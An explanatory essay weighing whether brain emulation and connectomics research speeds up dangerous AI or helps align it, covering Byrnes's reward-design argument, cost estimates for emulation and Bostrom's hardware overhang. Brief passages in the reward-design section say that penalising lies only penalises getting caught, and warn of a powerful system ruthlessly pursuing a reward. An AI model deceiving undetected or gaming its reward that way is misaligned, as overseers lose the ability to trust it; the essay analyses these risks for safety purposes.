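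The first two conditions are hard to meet together. Someone who thinks AI is almost impossible to control should also worry about the second transition, unless they expect emulated researchers to do much better than biological ones. The lead-time calculation is therefore important, and it looks much weaker after allowing for waiting, leaks and rivals.

The last condition follows from how much work emulation requires. Emulation can't arrive by surprise next year, so funding it matters mainly if AI is slow to develop. Funding it could suit a donor who wants superintelligence in time to prevent other catastrophes but is afraid to fund AI directly. It does little for someone who wants superintelligence as soon as possible or as late as possible.

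Timing is the easiest of the four to compare with current evidence. Schons expects that the first emulation models of simple animals, such as fruit flies or fish larvae, could arrive within years, but says mice and humans would require an enormous investment. The Allen Institute estimates that a human emulation is a few decades away. Somebody who expects other advanced AI within ten years would have to believe that money could remove most of that delay. The slow progression from small animals to people would at least give everyone some warning.

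*Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adopts many of Bostrom's considerations. It concludes that, for someone pessimistic about other forms of AI, emulation research could be extremely valuable if it made emulation substantially more likely to come first. It also warns that emulated people might be able to suffer, and that a totalitarian government made up of them could last a very long time because they wouldn't age or die. 80,000 Hours isn't sure that speeding up emulation would be good overall, but is reasonably confident that research on how to govern it could be important. Governance research wouldn't give AI developers any brain data or partial emulations.

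## The view that helpful and dangerous inputs can be separated

Governance research is an easy case because it produces nothing that an AI company could build with. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks some laboratory neuroscience is also worth doing despite its side effects. In a 2026 forum discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, he said he mostly agreed with the essay. If someone announced a plan to do emulation research without giving details, he would guess that the work was net harmful, though he would want to ask questions first.

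He objected that the argument is too general. He would ask what each piece of research enables and teaches, whether or not it counts as a partial brain emulation. His main example of research that passes this test is connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons.

### What a wiring diagram would reveal

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. One part, made up of the cortex and a few other regions, runs large-scale learning algorithms. He thinks the cortex uses much the same algorithm throughout, and that people would start building superhuman AI almost as soon as they understood it. The other part, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, is mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains the innate drives that make pain bad and make food good to a hungry person. Byrnes thinks it also contains the social instincts behind friendship and morality.

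In reinforcement learning terms, the Steering Subsystem calculates the reward and the cortex learns from it. Byrnes accepts that this account is controversial among neuroscientists, partly because they disagree about how broadly to define reinforcement learning.

Byrnes wants researchers to understand the Steering Subsystem first and the cortex much later. If they understood the cortex first, developers would have algorithms capable of running a powerful AI and might well want to make it compassionate, but wouldn't know how. He argues in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* that neuroscience is heading for this bad order, because nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex and its neighbours. The Steering Subsystem is also harder to understand. Byrnes describes it as a few thousand distinct groups of neurons with peculiar functions, such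 as tracking loneliness, and estimates that researchers carefully characterise about ten of them each year. At that rate, characterising 3,000 groups would take 300 years.

A connectome could speed this up by showing researchers which groups to study first. It would help an AI developer studying the cortex much less, because they would have something like the finished settings of a neural network without the program that trained it. Byrnes also thinks neuroscientists have already measured most of what a connectome could show about cortical circuits. They have a huge number of papers on the cortex and a dataset, MICrONS, that covers about a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with more than 500 million synapses.

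Marblestone and Payne make a similar case to policymakers in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, an essay published by IFP. They point out that nobody has a wiring diagram of the reward circuits that make mammals mostly cooperative. Byrnes, who had some part in the essay, says a White House document on funding priorities cited it.

A map of the mouse brain might not be enough, though. Byrnes is seriously concerned that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. A wiring diagram also omits many of the chemical signals that neurons use, and researchers would need a theory of what to look for before they could identify compassion in it. So the benefit depends on a lot of later work, which might fail.

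An emulation project would need the same knowledge. Byrnes expects that engineers who understood the cortex but not the innate drives could produce an emulation as intelligent as the original person but without what made that person safe. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* doubts that emulations would teach much about human values that people couldn't learn more easily from humans and language models. That doubt is reasonable if the goal is to learn what people value, but Byrnes wants to know what makes them care. A language model can describe kindness without showing an engineer how to build a system that values kindness for its own sake.

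### Whether the knowledge would arrive anyway

Byrnes has a general test for safety research that might also help AI developers, which is whether somebody has to make the discovery before advanced AI can exist. If so, developers will make it anyway, and a safety researcher who publishes it early mainly makes advanced AI arrive sooner. If not, the discovery may never be made unless somebody goes looking for it.

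Suppose advanced AI requires a certain learning algorithm, which developers would discover in ten years and need another five to turn into a working system. If a researcher publishes the algorithm today, the AI arrives in five years instead of fifteen, and everybody still has only five years to study the algorithm beforehand. A researcher who studied it in secret would have fifteen years, if secrecy held. Byrnes says he has been complaining for years about people who justify publishing such algorithms by pointing out that safety work needs them too.

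Reward design is different. A reward function is the part of a reinforcement learning program that scores what happens. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that teaches itself board games. It gets better and better at winning if its makers reward wins, and at losing if they reverse the scores and leave the rest of the learning algorithm unchanged. So developers can build a very capable system without knowing what they ought to reward, and Byrnes thinks they probably will. He remarks that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably have a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, with the rest on how to maximise it.

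The missing knowledge is hard to get. A developer can penalise an AI for lying only when someone catches the lie, so in practice the penalty is for getting caught. Byrnes argues in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* that nobody knows how to write a reward function that a powerful system could pursue ruthlessly with good results. He thinks a solution probably exists, because the human brain also chooses actions by reinforcement learning and planning, yet people aren't ruthless all the time. A companion piece, *Reward Function Design*, therefore proposes studying human social instincts as an example. Byrnes wants the map because he has some hypotheses about how those instincts work and says he needs connectomic and other experimental data to check them.

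But not all reward design is harmless. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* describes how engineers often replace a task's true measure of success, which may be very hard to learn from, with rewards that give more frequent guidance. A robot that scores a point only when it reaches a door may wander for a long time before it learns anything, so its engineer might also reward each step towards the door. Experts look for such rewards by trial and error, partly to make the system learn faster. Byrnes counts this technique as part of reward design, along with rewards for curiosity. Both could make a system more capable, so a funder would have to apply the test to each project rather than to the whole field.

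Research on social instincts might add capability too. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, reports on a meeting of about 60 researchers, entrepreneurs and funders. Participants hoped that the neuroscience of prosociality (helpful behaviour towards others) would make AI more capable as well as more likely to like people. The added capability would encourage companies to use the research, but it would also weaken the claim that the research does little for capability. Participants also warned about a half-finished version, an AI that understood people's feelings without sharing them.

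How much this matters depends on what kind of AI people build. Byrnes expects developers to return to systems that choose their actions mainly by reinforcement learning and planning, and says that large language models still mostly work by imitating human text. Someone who expects language models to keep improving has less reason to fund a map of the hypothalamus. But a commenter on his reward design post points out that reinforcement learning already plays a growing part in training language models, and thinks many of the same questions about rewards apply to them.

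### Scanning, neuron models and nanoscale probes

Some supporters of emulation have suggested a simpler division, funding better brain scanning but not better models of neurons. Emulation needs both, while neuromorphic AI might benefit from the neuron models but get little from the scans. Evolution fitted the brain's layout to how biological neurons behave, so copying that layout into a network of very different artificial neurons might not work well.

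But AI developers could also use the data to train an ordinary neural network to reproduce recorded brain activity, much as they train a language model to reproduce text. The network might pick up some of the brain's abilities even if nobody had a good model of a neuron. Because the data is expensive, its owners would have reason to look for such uses during the years between scanning an insect-sized piece of brain and scanning a whole person. This objection is strongest for recordings of living brains. A wiring diagram of dead tissue would be harder to use this way, though it might still suggest a useful structure for a network.

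Scanning also leaves the hard part, modelling the brain, undone. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes explains why he doubts that we can emulate brains without understanding them. If he is right, a funder who pays only for scanners is relying on other people to do the dangerous modelling later, preferably when the scans are ready and emulation can follow quickly.

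Eth proposes nanoscale neural probes as a technology that emulation needs and neuromorphic AI can probably do without. These sensors would be small enough to record activity inside cells and synapses in a living brain, in large numbers at once. Nobody had built them in 2017, when Eth proposed them. Electron microscopes show the structure of dead tissue but not its activity, MRI scans aren't detailed enough, and electrodes that record from single cells can't cover large circuits. Bostrom and Sandberg had suggested combining automated scans of dead brains with laboratory experiments on neurons. Eth is very doubtful that this would be enough, because so much of the brain's processing happens inside cells, and cells can behave differently outside a living brain.

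Probes would help neuromorphic AI too, by advancing neuroscience. Eth argues that they could still make it less likely to come first. Suppose, with invented dates, that probes bring emulation forward by six years and neuromorphic AI by three, and do nothing for AI designed from scratch:

| Years until each arrives without probes | Years until each arrives with probes | Effect on which comes first |
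|---|---|---|
| Neuromorphic 30, emulation 32, from scratch 45 | Neuromorphic 27, emulation 26, from scratch 45 | Emulation overtakes neuromorphic AI |
| From scratch 20, neuromorphic 30, emulation 32 | From scratch 20, neuromorphic 27, emulation 26 | None |
| From scratch 28, neuromorphic 30, emulation 35 | From scratch 28, neuromorphic 27, emulation 29 | Neuromorphic AI overtakes AI designed from scratch |

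The last row is the bad outcome. Eth thinks it is less likely than the first, because emulation and neuromorphic AI have a lot in common and should arrive fairly close together, while AI designed from scratch is different enough from both that it could easily arrive much earlier or much later. This is a guess about how far apart these kinds of AI will arrive, and Eth says the conclusions are uncertain because the analysis simplifies a great deal, for instance by sorting all advanced AI into three kinds. Eth also thinks an individual can do more by speeding up probes than by trying to slow neuroscience, since far fewer people work on probes.

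Eth and Byrnes both favour collecting details of the brain that a neuromorphic developer could mostly manage without, but they disagree about where those details are. Byrnes doesn't worry much about a map of the cortex because it shows the cortex at only one moment. Using probes to record living synapses in the cortex while an animal learns seems much more likely to reveal the algorithm he wants people to discover last. A project could agree to use its probes only in the hypothalamus, but somebody else could put the same probes in the cortex.

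Byrnes's approach also conflicts with the rule about funding scans but not models. He wants researchers to understand how the cells in the Steering Subsystem work, which means modelling some of them. The rule also doesn't distinguish between regions of the brain, which could matter if scans can't reach them all. A commenter in the 2026 discussion remembered reading that the most promising near-term methods of detailed imaging reach only the outer few millimetres or centimetres of the brain. Such methods would mostly show the cortex and miss the deeper regions Byrnes cares about. Another commenter replied that ultrasound can already map blood vessels throughout the head, and that a company is working on making it far more detailed. Researchers who slice up a preserved brain can reach all of it.

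### Whether funders can trust small side effects

The 2026 essay defines emulation research as work that helps people reproduce, in a computer, the structure that makes humans intelligent. Its author isn't entirely opposed to connectomics, and a map of the hypothalamus alone might not count as emulation research. But an emulation project would also map the cortex, and the author thinks publishing even a mouse connectome would probably make partial emulations significantly easier to build. Byrnes replied that the cortex is the hard and important part of a mouse's intelligence, and that a full map would add little to what neuroscientists already know about it. The author mostly deferred to him on the neuroscience, but wondered whether human cortex might be different enough to give AI developers new ideas.

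They disagreed more about Byrnes's general approach. It reminded the author of people who wanted to build frontier AI systems to study their safety, and who accepted that this would speed up AI somewhat. Byrnes agreed that many people had proposed such trade-offs and that the results had been bad. But he thought rejecting every later proposal was an overreaction, like ignoring all warnings of catastrophe because earlier ones were false. He thought each argument had to be judged separately, and that some of the past ones were poor. He would treat bringing AI forward as a serious harm, but one that a large enough benefit could outweigh.

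Byrnes also pointed out that nobody could publish any work on AI alignment if even the faintest chance of slightly accelerating AI progress ruled it out. The author had co-written a paper on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, and Byrnes thought it clearly failed that standard. The author agreed, and said that in hindsight the paper probably shouldn't have been published.

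According to the author, grantmakers had also failed to see which projects would turn out badly, and had therefore funded significantly more harmful work. The author compared them to customers at a used-car lot that probably has a good car somewhere. A customer who can't tell which car is good should shop elsewhere. Inspecting the cars helps, but the customer should still give heavy weight to the lot's bad record.

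Byrnes's test is meant to make the inspection more reliable, and it rules out one common mistake. But one of his own examples supports the author. He described a researcher who had trained in AI safety, worked at a nonprofit nominally focused on it, and sincerely believed that a new kind of AI would be safer. Byrnes thought the work would only speed up AI development, with no benefit to safety. He expects such people to convince their friends, colleagues and regulators as thoroughly as they have convinced themselves. If so, a funder without Byrnes's expertise could easily back the wrong project, and might not know which expert to ask.

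Another of the author's objections would apply even if funders had perfect judgement. The author thought reward design was probably safe and worth somebody's time, but expected it to fail, partly because it was safe. To give a new mind good values, people have to understand what values are and whether the mind would keep them as it thought about them and changed itself, a property the author called reflective stability. The author doubted that anyone could work this out without addressing the central questions about how intelligence works, and answers to those questions would also help people build AI.

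Byrnes thought the author was asking for something impossible and unnecessary. He argued that every generation hands the world to another whose decisions it can't predict. People try to raise decent successors, and they don't consider it a failure that they can't solve reflective stability for them. He thought it was hard but possible to give an AI a good disposition in the same sense, even though nobody could foresee all its decisions. The author replied that people can trust future humans to share human values because they are human, but an AI designed from scratch doesn't start with that advantage.

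This is probably their deepest disagreement, and a wiring diagram won't settle it soon. If Byrnes is right, researchers wouldn't need a full theory of minds to copy the parts of the human reward system that produce kindness. If the author is right, they might copy those parts successfully and still not know what a much more intelligent system would do with them.

They also disagree about how long people could hold AI back. The author thinks treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay it considerably, though not forever. Byrnes finds this very unlikely because it would require restraining basic research worldwide. He mentions that basic research that might make uranium enrichment cheaper is still legal, and that the United States once tried and failed to control exports of an algorithm. If AI is coming anyway, he wants slow projects such as connectomics to start now. He thinks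 even a future generation with enhanced intelligence would have better odds if it inherited the data.

The author illustrated the trade-off with rough numbers, warning that they might be unfair to Byrnes. In the example, a project shortens a 30-year pause to 28 years and adds 0.1% to the chance of solving alignment within ten years. The author would reject that trade, because it breaks even if each year of delay improves humanity's chances by 0.05 percentage points, and the author thinks a year is worth more than that. Byrnes thinks his preferred project probably wouldn't bring AI forward at all. If the chance of losing the two years were only one in 20, the expected loss would be about five weeks, and the project would be worthwhile unless a year of delay improved humanity's chances by more than one percentage point. Byrnes also thinks the project is fairly likely to teach people something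 important about alignment, so he would presumably estimate a larger benefit too. The two dropped the subject without agreeing on any of the numbers.

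## The view that careless developers do not need the help

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, quantifies the acceleration that Byrnes and the essay's author argued about. It estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. On this view, an emulation project does little harm and little good, because other kinds of AI will arrive well before a human emulation and the people building them take almost nothing from neuroscience. The memo's author did many of the calculations with Claude, an AI model, and calls them rough.

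### Why a human emulation would come late

The memo treats emulation as two separate problems. One is scanning a particular brain. The other, which the author calls functionalization, is finding the rules by which neurons respond to their inputs and change over time.

The challenge in scanning a human brain is mostly its scale, with about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. Today's electron microscopes would need about 190,000 machine-years to image it, at a cost of roughly $100 billion. The memo estimates about $4 billion for expansion microscopy, in which technicians swell the tissue with a gel until an ordinary light microscope can pick out the synapses. But that figure assumes engineers can combine the fastest existing microscopes with the best existing tissue preparation, which come from different projects. Schons, extrapolating from mice at current equipment prices, gets about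 $100 billion for a first human wiring diagram. If that estimate is closer, emulation is even further off than the memo suggests.

The cost of working out the rules is harder to estimate. Biophysicists have good equations for how a neuron responds over milliseconds. They know much less about how synapses change over hours and days, because the microscopes that show a synapse in enough detail require dead tissue, so nobody can examine the same synapse twice. Researchers could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and then kill and examine them at different times. The memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and that 100 million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many would be needed. A copy with slightly wrong rules might be coherent but have a different personality and learn differently, like a person on long-term medication.

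Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's, could be ready in three to eight years. If that works, then on an optimistic schedule a mouse brain could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human brain by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The mouse could take ten years longer, and the human 20 to 50 years longer. (The memo uses this estimate, though its summary gives the mid-2040s as the earliest date.) Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic brains assembled from many individuals' data. A copy of a particular person, chosen because people trust them, would come later.

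The memo's author expects artificial general intelligence within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Such an AI could speed up emulation, but it would still have to wait for neurons to mature in dishes and for technicians or robots to process the tissue. The author allows 3–12 months to find the rules, 2–4 months to test the method on mice and 2–4 months to scan a person. These stages mostly have to follow one another, so they add up to 7–20 months. The emulation would then arrive too late to help with the arrival of general AI, unless governments had paused further development.

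If this timing argument is right, it reduces the benefit of emulation research more than the harm, because partial results could still reach AI developers within a few years. To establish that careless developers don't need the help, the memo has to show that they would gain little from brain research at any stage.

### What it would cost to run an emulation

According to the memo, one emulated person would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or the equivalent in newer chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

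The calculation starts from a brain model in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025). The model divides each neuron into five compartments and updates everything 10,000 times a second. For a human brain, this takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second). An H100 manages about 6.7 × 10¹³ on this kind of work, so a straightforward program would need:

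1.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 6.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 209,000 chips

Most of that effort is wasted, because neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second and nothing has happened at more than 99.9% of the updates. A program that updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it could run 10 to 50 times faster overall. Memory then becomes the limit, because the chips have to store the state of every synapse, active or not.

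Other memory estimates roughly support the memo. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 1–2 terabytes for a mouse brain. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons, which suggests 1.2–2.4 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Schons estimates 1–3 petabytes for a human brain. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 1–3 petabytes would fill 12,500 to 37,500 of them, close to the memo's range. But the memo's author also wants the emulation to learn, which means storing more about each synapse, and estimates a total of 3–5 petabytes. That would fill 37,500 to 62,500 chips, so fitting the emulation within the memo's range seems to require further compression. Schons also arrives at 20,000 chips, but for the simplest kind of model neuron, so the close match with the middle of the memo's range is partly a coincidence.

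Speed is a bigger problem for anyone who wants emulated safety researchers. All the chips have to finish simulating one step of 0.1 milliseconds before any can begin the next. To run an emulation at *N* times human speed, they have to finish each step in 100/*N* microseconds. At five times human speed, that is 20 microseconds, of which the neurons take about 11, leaving nine for synapses and communication. At 100 times human speed, it is one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return. The author therefore puts the limit at about five times human speed with current equipment. At that speed, Salamon's project with a four-year lead would get 20 subjective years instead of 4,000.

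Nobody has come close to simulating a human brain even at normal speed. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips at 1/120 of normal speed. They had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain.

The memo's dollar figures apply today's prices to something that probably won't exist before the 2040s, so they shouldn't be treated as a forecast. If the price of computing halved every three years for 20 years, an hour of emulation would fall from $40,000 to about $400. If the emulation ran at five times human speed, an hour of the person's work would cost $80, less than the $200 that the memo gives for a senior professional. But AI would become cheaper too. The chips for one emulation could currently run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, and cheaper chips wouldn't change that ratio. The comparison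 with AI is therefore more persuasive than the comparison with wages.

Emulated people are poor competitors because they are expensive to run, but this doesn't prevent spillover, since a looser imitation of the brain could run on much less hardware. The memo cites an estimate by Carlsmith (2020) that about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s might be enough to do what a brain does without copying its biology. That is 300 to 1,000 times less than even the memo's streamlined emulation needs.

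### What the virtual fruit fly showed

In March 2026 a start-up called Eon Systems showed a video of a virtual fruit fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust off itself, and then eating. The Decoder reported the company's claim in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The announcement, reposted in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*, attributes the behaviours to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". Yet according to the memo, emulation of a whole fly is still out of reach.

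The company's own technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest than the announcement and explains the difference. The program repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world activate the matching sensory neurons. Sugar on the legs activates taste neurons, for example, and dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
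2. A model of about 140,000 simplified neurons, wired according to a real fly's connectome, works out how the brain responds.
3. The program reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Two of them control steering and another controls forward speed.
4. Separate controllers turn those commands into movements of a simulated body, which changes what the fly senses next.

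The team had used machine learning to train the walking controllers to imitate real flies. So the connectome helps determine when the fly turns, cleans itself or eats, but not how it moves its six legs. The team also chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 of these neurons, but the program uses only a handful. The virtual fly has a detailed visual system, but Eon Systems calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on behaviour.

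The brain model dates from 2024. The announcement's claim of 95% accuracy refers to that earlier version, which had no body. Schons points out that most of the virtual brain was silenced in the 2024 work so that it wouldn't interfere with feeding.

Zanichelli and colleagues list what they consider the minimum for calling something an emulation at all, before anyone asks how accurate it is. Philip Shiu, who worked on the virtual fly, is one of the co-authors. The fly falls short on several of their criteria:

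| Property | Minimum for an emulation | Eon's fly |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | Roughly the whole body's neurons | The brain, without the nerve cord |
| Neurons | Several compartments each | A single point each |
| Learning | Connections strengthen, weaken, grow and disappear | Largely missing |
| Chemical signals such as hormones | Several systems that affect one another | Largely missing |

The missing nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, may be important. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a map of the entire fly nervous system, published in June 2026. The map challenges the idea that the brain controls behaviour centrally.

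The memo's judgement is therefore compatible with the video. Eon made useful progress by joining several published models and getting recognisable behaviour, but it didn't reproduce a whole fly. The company says the result doesn't prove that wiring alone is enough to recover everything a fly does. There is no sign yet of spillover from the brain model to machine learning, although machine learning helped the model to walk.

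### What AI has taken from neuroscience

Early AI borrowed a good deal from the study of the brain. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that could perform logic, and Donald Hebb proposed that neurons that fire together strengthen their connections. *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning* says both ideas inspired the Perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early learning machine. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) also traces Hopfield networks, which store and recall patterns, back to Hebb's rule. Much later, research on the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, inspired the Neural Turing Machine, a neural network with a separate memory.

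Not everyone in AI wanted help from neuroscience. Blake Richards, who works on both brains and AI, recalls in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that an early school of AI based on logic and hand-written rules expected little from it. The networks that eventually succeeded came from the other school, so AI has drawn at least something from the brain.

Sources disagree about how much AI owes to neuroscience. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired methods, says advances in deep learning were made possible "in large part" by breakthroughs in neuroscience. The memo's author credits neuroscience with about 20% of AI's progress over its whole history, on a generous count, but only about 5% over the past 15 years and almost nothing in the last five.

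This disagreement is partly about what counts as borrowing. Temporal-difference learning, a central method in reinforcement learning, closely resembles the behaviour of dopamine neurons. But Richard Sutton developed it from psychology and mathematics nearly a decade before Wolfram Schultz published the dopamine finding in 1997. The memo cites Gershman (2024), who argues that in the standard examples ideas have mostly passed from AI to neuroscience.

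AI already helps neuroscience. *5 amazing visuals* (Januszewski and Jain) describes how it helped researchers map more than 166,000 neurons in a male fruit fly. In *From generative AI to the brain*, Gros (2025) recommends that neuroscientists check whether the principles behind generative AI also operate in the brain.

There is no public evidence that any leading AI system of 2025 or 2026 depends on recent brain data. Even people who want AI to use such data mostly write about it as something still to be tried:

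- *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes training large, general-purpose models directly on human brain data.
- *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) recommends giving such models the ability to act and a memory for particular events, and says they currently lack a grounding in the consequences of actions.
- *The brain as a blueprint* lists recent findings about brain rhythms, inhibitory neurons and the way connections change, and urges machine learning researchers to take notice of them.

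AI companies keep much of their training secret, so one of them could be using brain data without saying so. The memo's author doubts on economic grounds that such data would be important. The world spends $100–200 billion a year on AI research and only $2–4 billion on the most relevant neuroscience. If brain research were a cheap way to improve AI, companies could afford to buy more of it.

A count of borrowed algorithms would miss other kinds of help, though. Google wrote the program TensorStore to handle the enormous datasets in its brain-mapping work, and machine learning researchers now use it widely, according to Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*. Brain mapping did help AI in this case, but AI companies could presumably have written something similar themselves.

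### A company looking for the brain's algorithm

At least one group of investors does think brain research is worth paying for. Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist, and Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, founded the company Flourish in 2025. In *Flourish*, Chowdhry describes the company's aim as discovering the brain's "core algorithm" and using it to build more efficient AI.

Deutscher (2026), in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, writes that Flourish has raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation and that Bezos provided about a fifth of the money. Both claims rely on a report in Wired. Five weeks earlier, Bloomberg Law's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) cited people familiar with talks at the same valuation but did not give the amount being raised.

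Flourish plans to set up its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes to study cortical columns, structures in the cortex that may be important for processing information. The company wants to cut the energy AI uses by more than a factor of ten, and Deutscher reports that it expects a breakthrough within five years. Sooner than that, it wants to put a continuously learning model on consumer devices.

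Byrnes wants people to understand the cortex last, and Flourish is starting there. Flourish's interest in continuous learning is also a problem for the memo. The memo's author thinks the rules by which synapses change over hours and days are the most valuable thing an emulation funder could pay for in advance, and says almost nobody is working on them. A project that discovered those rules might have exactly what Flourish is looking for. Five years is also well before anyone expects a human emulation, so the timing argument doesn't apply.

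None of this shows that Flourish will succeed. Its investors are betting on a large payoff, so they don't need to think success is likely. A company with $500 million also needs other people's leaks less, because it can buy microscopes and hire neuroscientists. If the memo is right that the world spends $1–2 billion a year on the relevant neuroscience, Flourish has raised the equivalent of three to six months of that spending. Free brain maps would still save it time, and they could matter more to a rival with less money.

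### What the past record can prove

The memo gets its estimate of one day by multiplying two fractions. The author guesses that neuroscience is responsible for 3% of current AI progress, and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. The product is 0.21% of a year, or about 0.8 days. The memo's low and high estimates are 0.2 and four days. It gives several figures for neuroscience spending, but even the lowest, $0.5 billion a year, would only raise the central estimate to about two days.

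The 3% is more questionable. The author based it mainly on past breakthroughs and present spending, and thinks the most likely value is zero. The author also considers a different pattern, in which neuroscience has a 20% chance each decade of supplying a missing idea that brings AI forward by five years. That averages out to a year per decade, so the $100 million would bring AI forward by about two and a half days on average. Under this pattern, the money would have about a one in 700 chance of bringing AI forward by five years, and would otherwise make no difference.

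Even that calculation assumes that emulation research is no more likely than other neuroscience to find the missing idea. Anyone worried about partial emulations would disagree, since an emulation project aims to get the brain's abilities working in a computer. If each dollar spent on emulation were ten times as likely to produce the idea, the chance would be about one in 70, and the average would be nearly four weeks.

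Five years without an important borrowing are also weaker evidence than they seem. If the chance of one were 10% each year, there would be a 59% chance of none in five years and a 65% chance of at least one in the next ten.

AI developers have also had very little detailed brain data to borrow from, so their past lack of interest is weak evidence about what they would do with more. Researchers published the wiring of a complete adult fly brain only in 2024, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. Schons now thinks a mouse map is possible in about five years for $100 million, far below the billions that the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023. Expansion microscopy makes the imaging easier, protein labels can give each neuron its own colour, and a Google program called PATHFINDER cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

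Better AI could make such maps easier to exploit, because it could search them for patterns that human neuroscientists had missed. But if AI keeps improving without help from neuroscience, companies may have little use for ideas from a mouse brain by the time anyone can extract them. The danger is greater if progress stalls, because companies would then have a reason to study whatever brain data existed, and plenty of computers to test ideas from it.

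## Whether computing power can replace understanding

Bostrom argues that as hardware improves, developers can build machine intelligence with less insight into how it works. If he is right, a company with enough computers might not need ideas from a mouse brain, and the chips needed for brain emulation could be more useful to reckless developers than the brain data.

### Why Bostrom worries about faster hardware

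A programmer with a fast enough computer can get by with a wasteful algorithm or evolutionary search instead of a good algorithm. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom expects better hardware to make such brute force more common, and probably to increase the danger, since developers will understand less about what they have made. Better hardware would also bring machine intelligence sooner and help small projects, which he thinks are less likely to care about safety, compete with large ones.

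He also worries about hardware overhang. Suppose a million emulated people are at work when somebody invents an AI that needs a thousandth as much computing power as an emulation. The computers running the emulations could immediately run a billion copies of the new AI instead. If computers had been scarce, the AI's makers would have had to wait for new chips before running more than a few copies.

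The size of an overhang is hard to measure in advance because it depends on how efficient the new method turns out to be. In *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, AI Impacts calculated that if all the world's computers at the time had run AI as efficient as the human brain, they would have added the equivalent of fewer than 100 million brains. With a median estimate of the brain's computing power, they would have added the equivalent of only 100 to 1,000 brains. The world has far more computers now, but people still disagree about how much computing a brain does.

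An overhang would speed up the transition. Bostrom considers this a mixed effect, because it leaves less time to react but makes a world of competing powers less likely. An overhang would also make it harder to limit how much hardware an AI could reach. On balance, he thinks faster hardware is bad for the long-term future. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might disagree, because most of them will die within a century unless some advanced technology saves them.

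### Objections from the reading group

The 2015 reading group recorded two objections from Kenzi Amodei, who agreed that Bostrom was probably right about hardware overall.

Bostrom assumes that the world is fairly safe until AI arrives, so a delay does little harm. Amodei questioned this. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, but nobody has seen a civilisation spreading out from any of them. Some step between a lifeless star and such a civilisation must therefore be extremely unlikely. If that step is still ahead of us, something usually stops civilisations like ours. It probably isn't runaway AI, because we would see that spreading through space too. So perhaps people should worry more about other dangers that could arrive before AI, including ones nobody has thought of. Slower hardware would leave the world exposed to them for longer.

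One commenter replied that an AI could destroy a civilisation and then stay on its home planet. Another thought the known risks weren't nearly deadly enough to explain why we see no alien civilisations, which made it more likely that the unlikely step was in the past. Amodei's argument also suggests that AI is harder to build than people think, which fits badly with how quickly AI has improved since 2015.

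Amodei's other objection was about the benefits of hardware. Bostrom accepts that better computers have done some good, such as making possible the internet, which helped people who worry about AI find one another. But he thinks existing computers are probably good enough for most tools that help people communicate and deliberate. Amodei replied that people in the 1800s could have said the same about their machines. This reply is a good reason to expect unforeseen benefits, but Bostrom could accept it and still think the dangers are greater.

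Both objections are consistent with the claim that hardware can substitute for insight. The reading-group summary illustrates this trade-off with a curve for the board game Go. Every combination of hardware and software on the curve plays equally well, so a worse program needs a faster machine. How far such a curve extends is less clear. Ahuja and Schmidt summarise two opposing views in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. Yudkowsky holds that progress depends on new kinds of algorithm, and that no amount of computing would have made ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot with scripted replies, perform like the language model GPT-3. Shulman and another commenter hold that researchers find the best algorithms for a given amount of computing power fairly soon after they get that much.

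These views are partly compatible. A faster computer can't make a hopeless method work, but it lets researchers test more methods and find a better one. They may learn that the new method works without learning why.

### What it would cost to rerun evolution

Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding, so it is the extreme case of brute force. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) estimates how fast a computer would have to be to repeat the process in a year.

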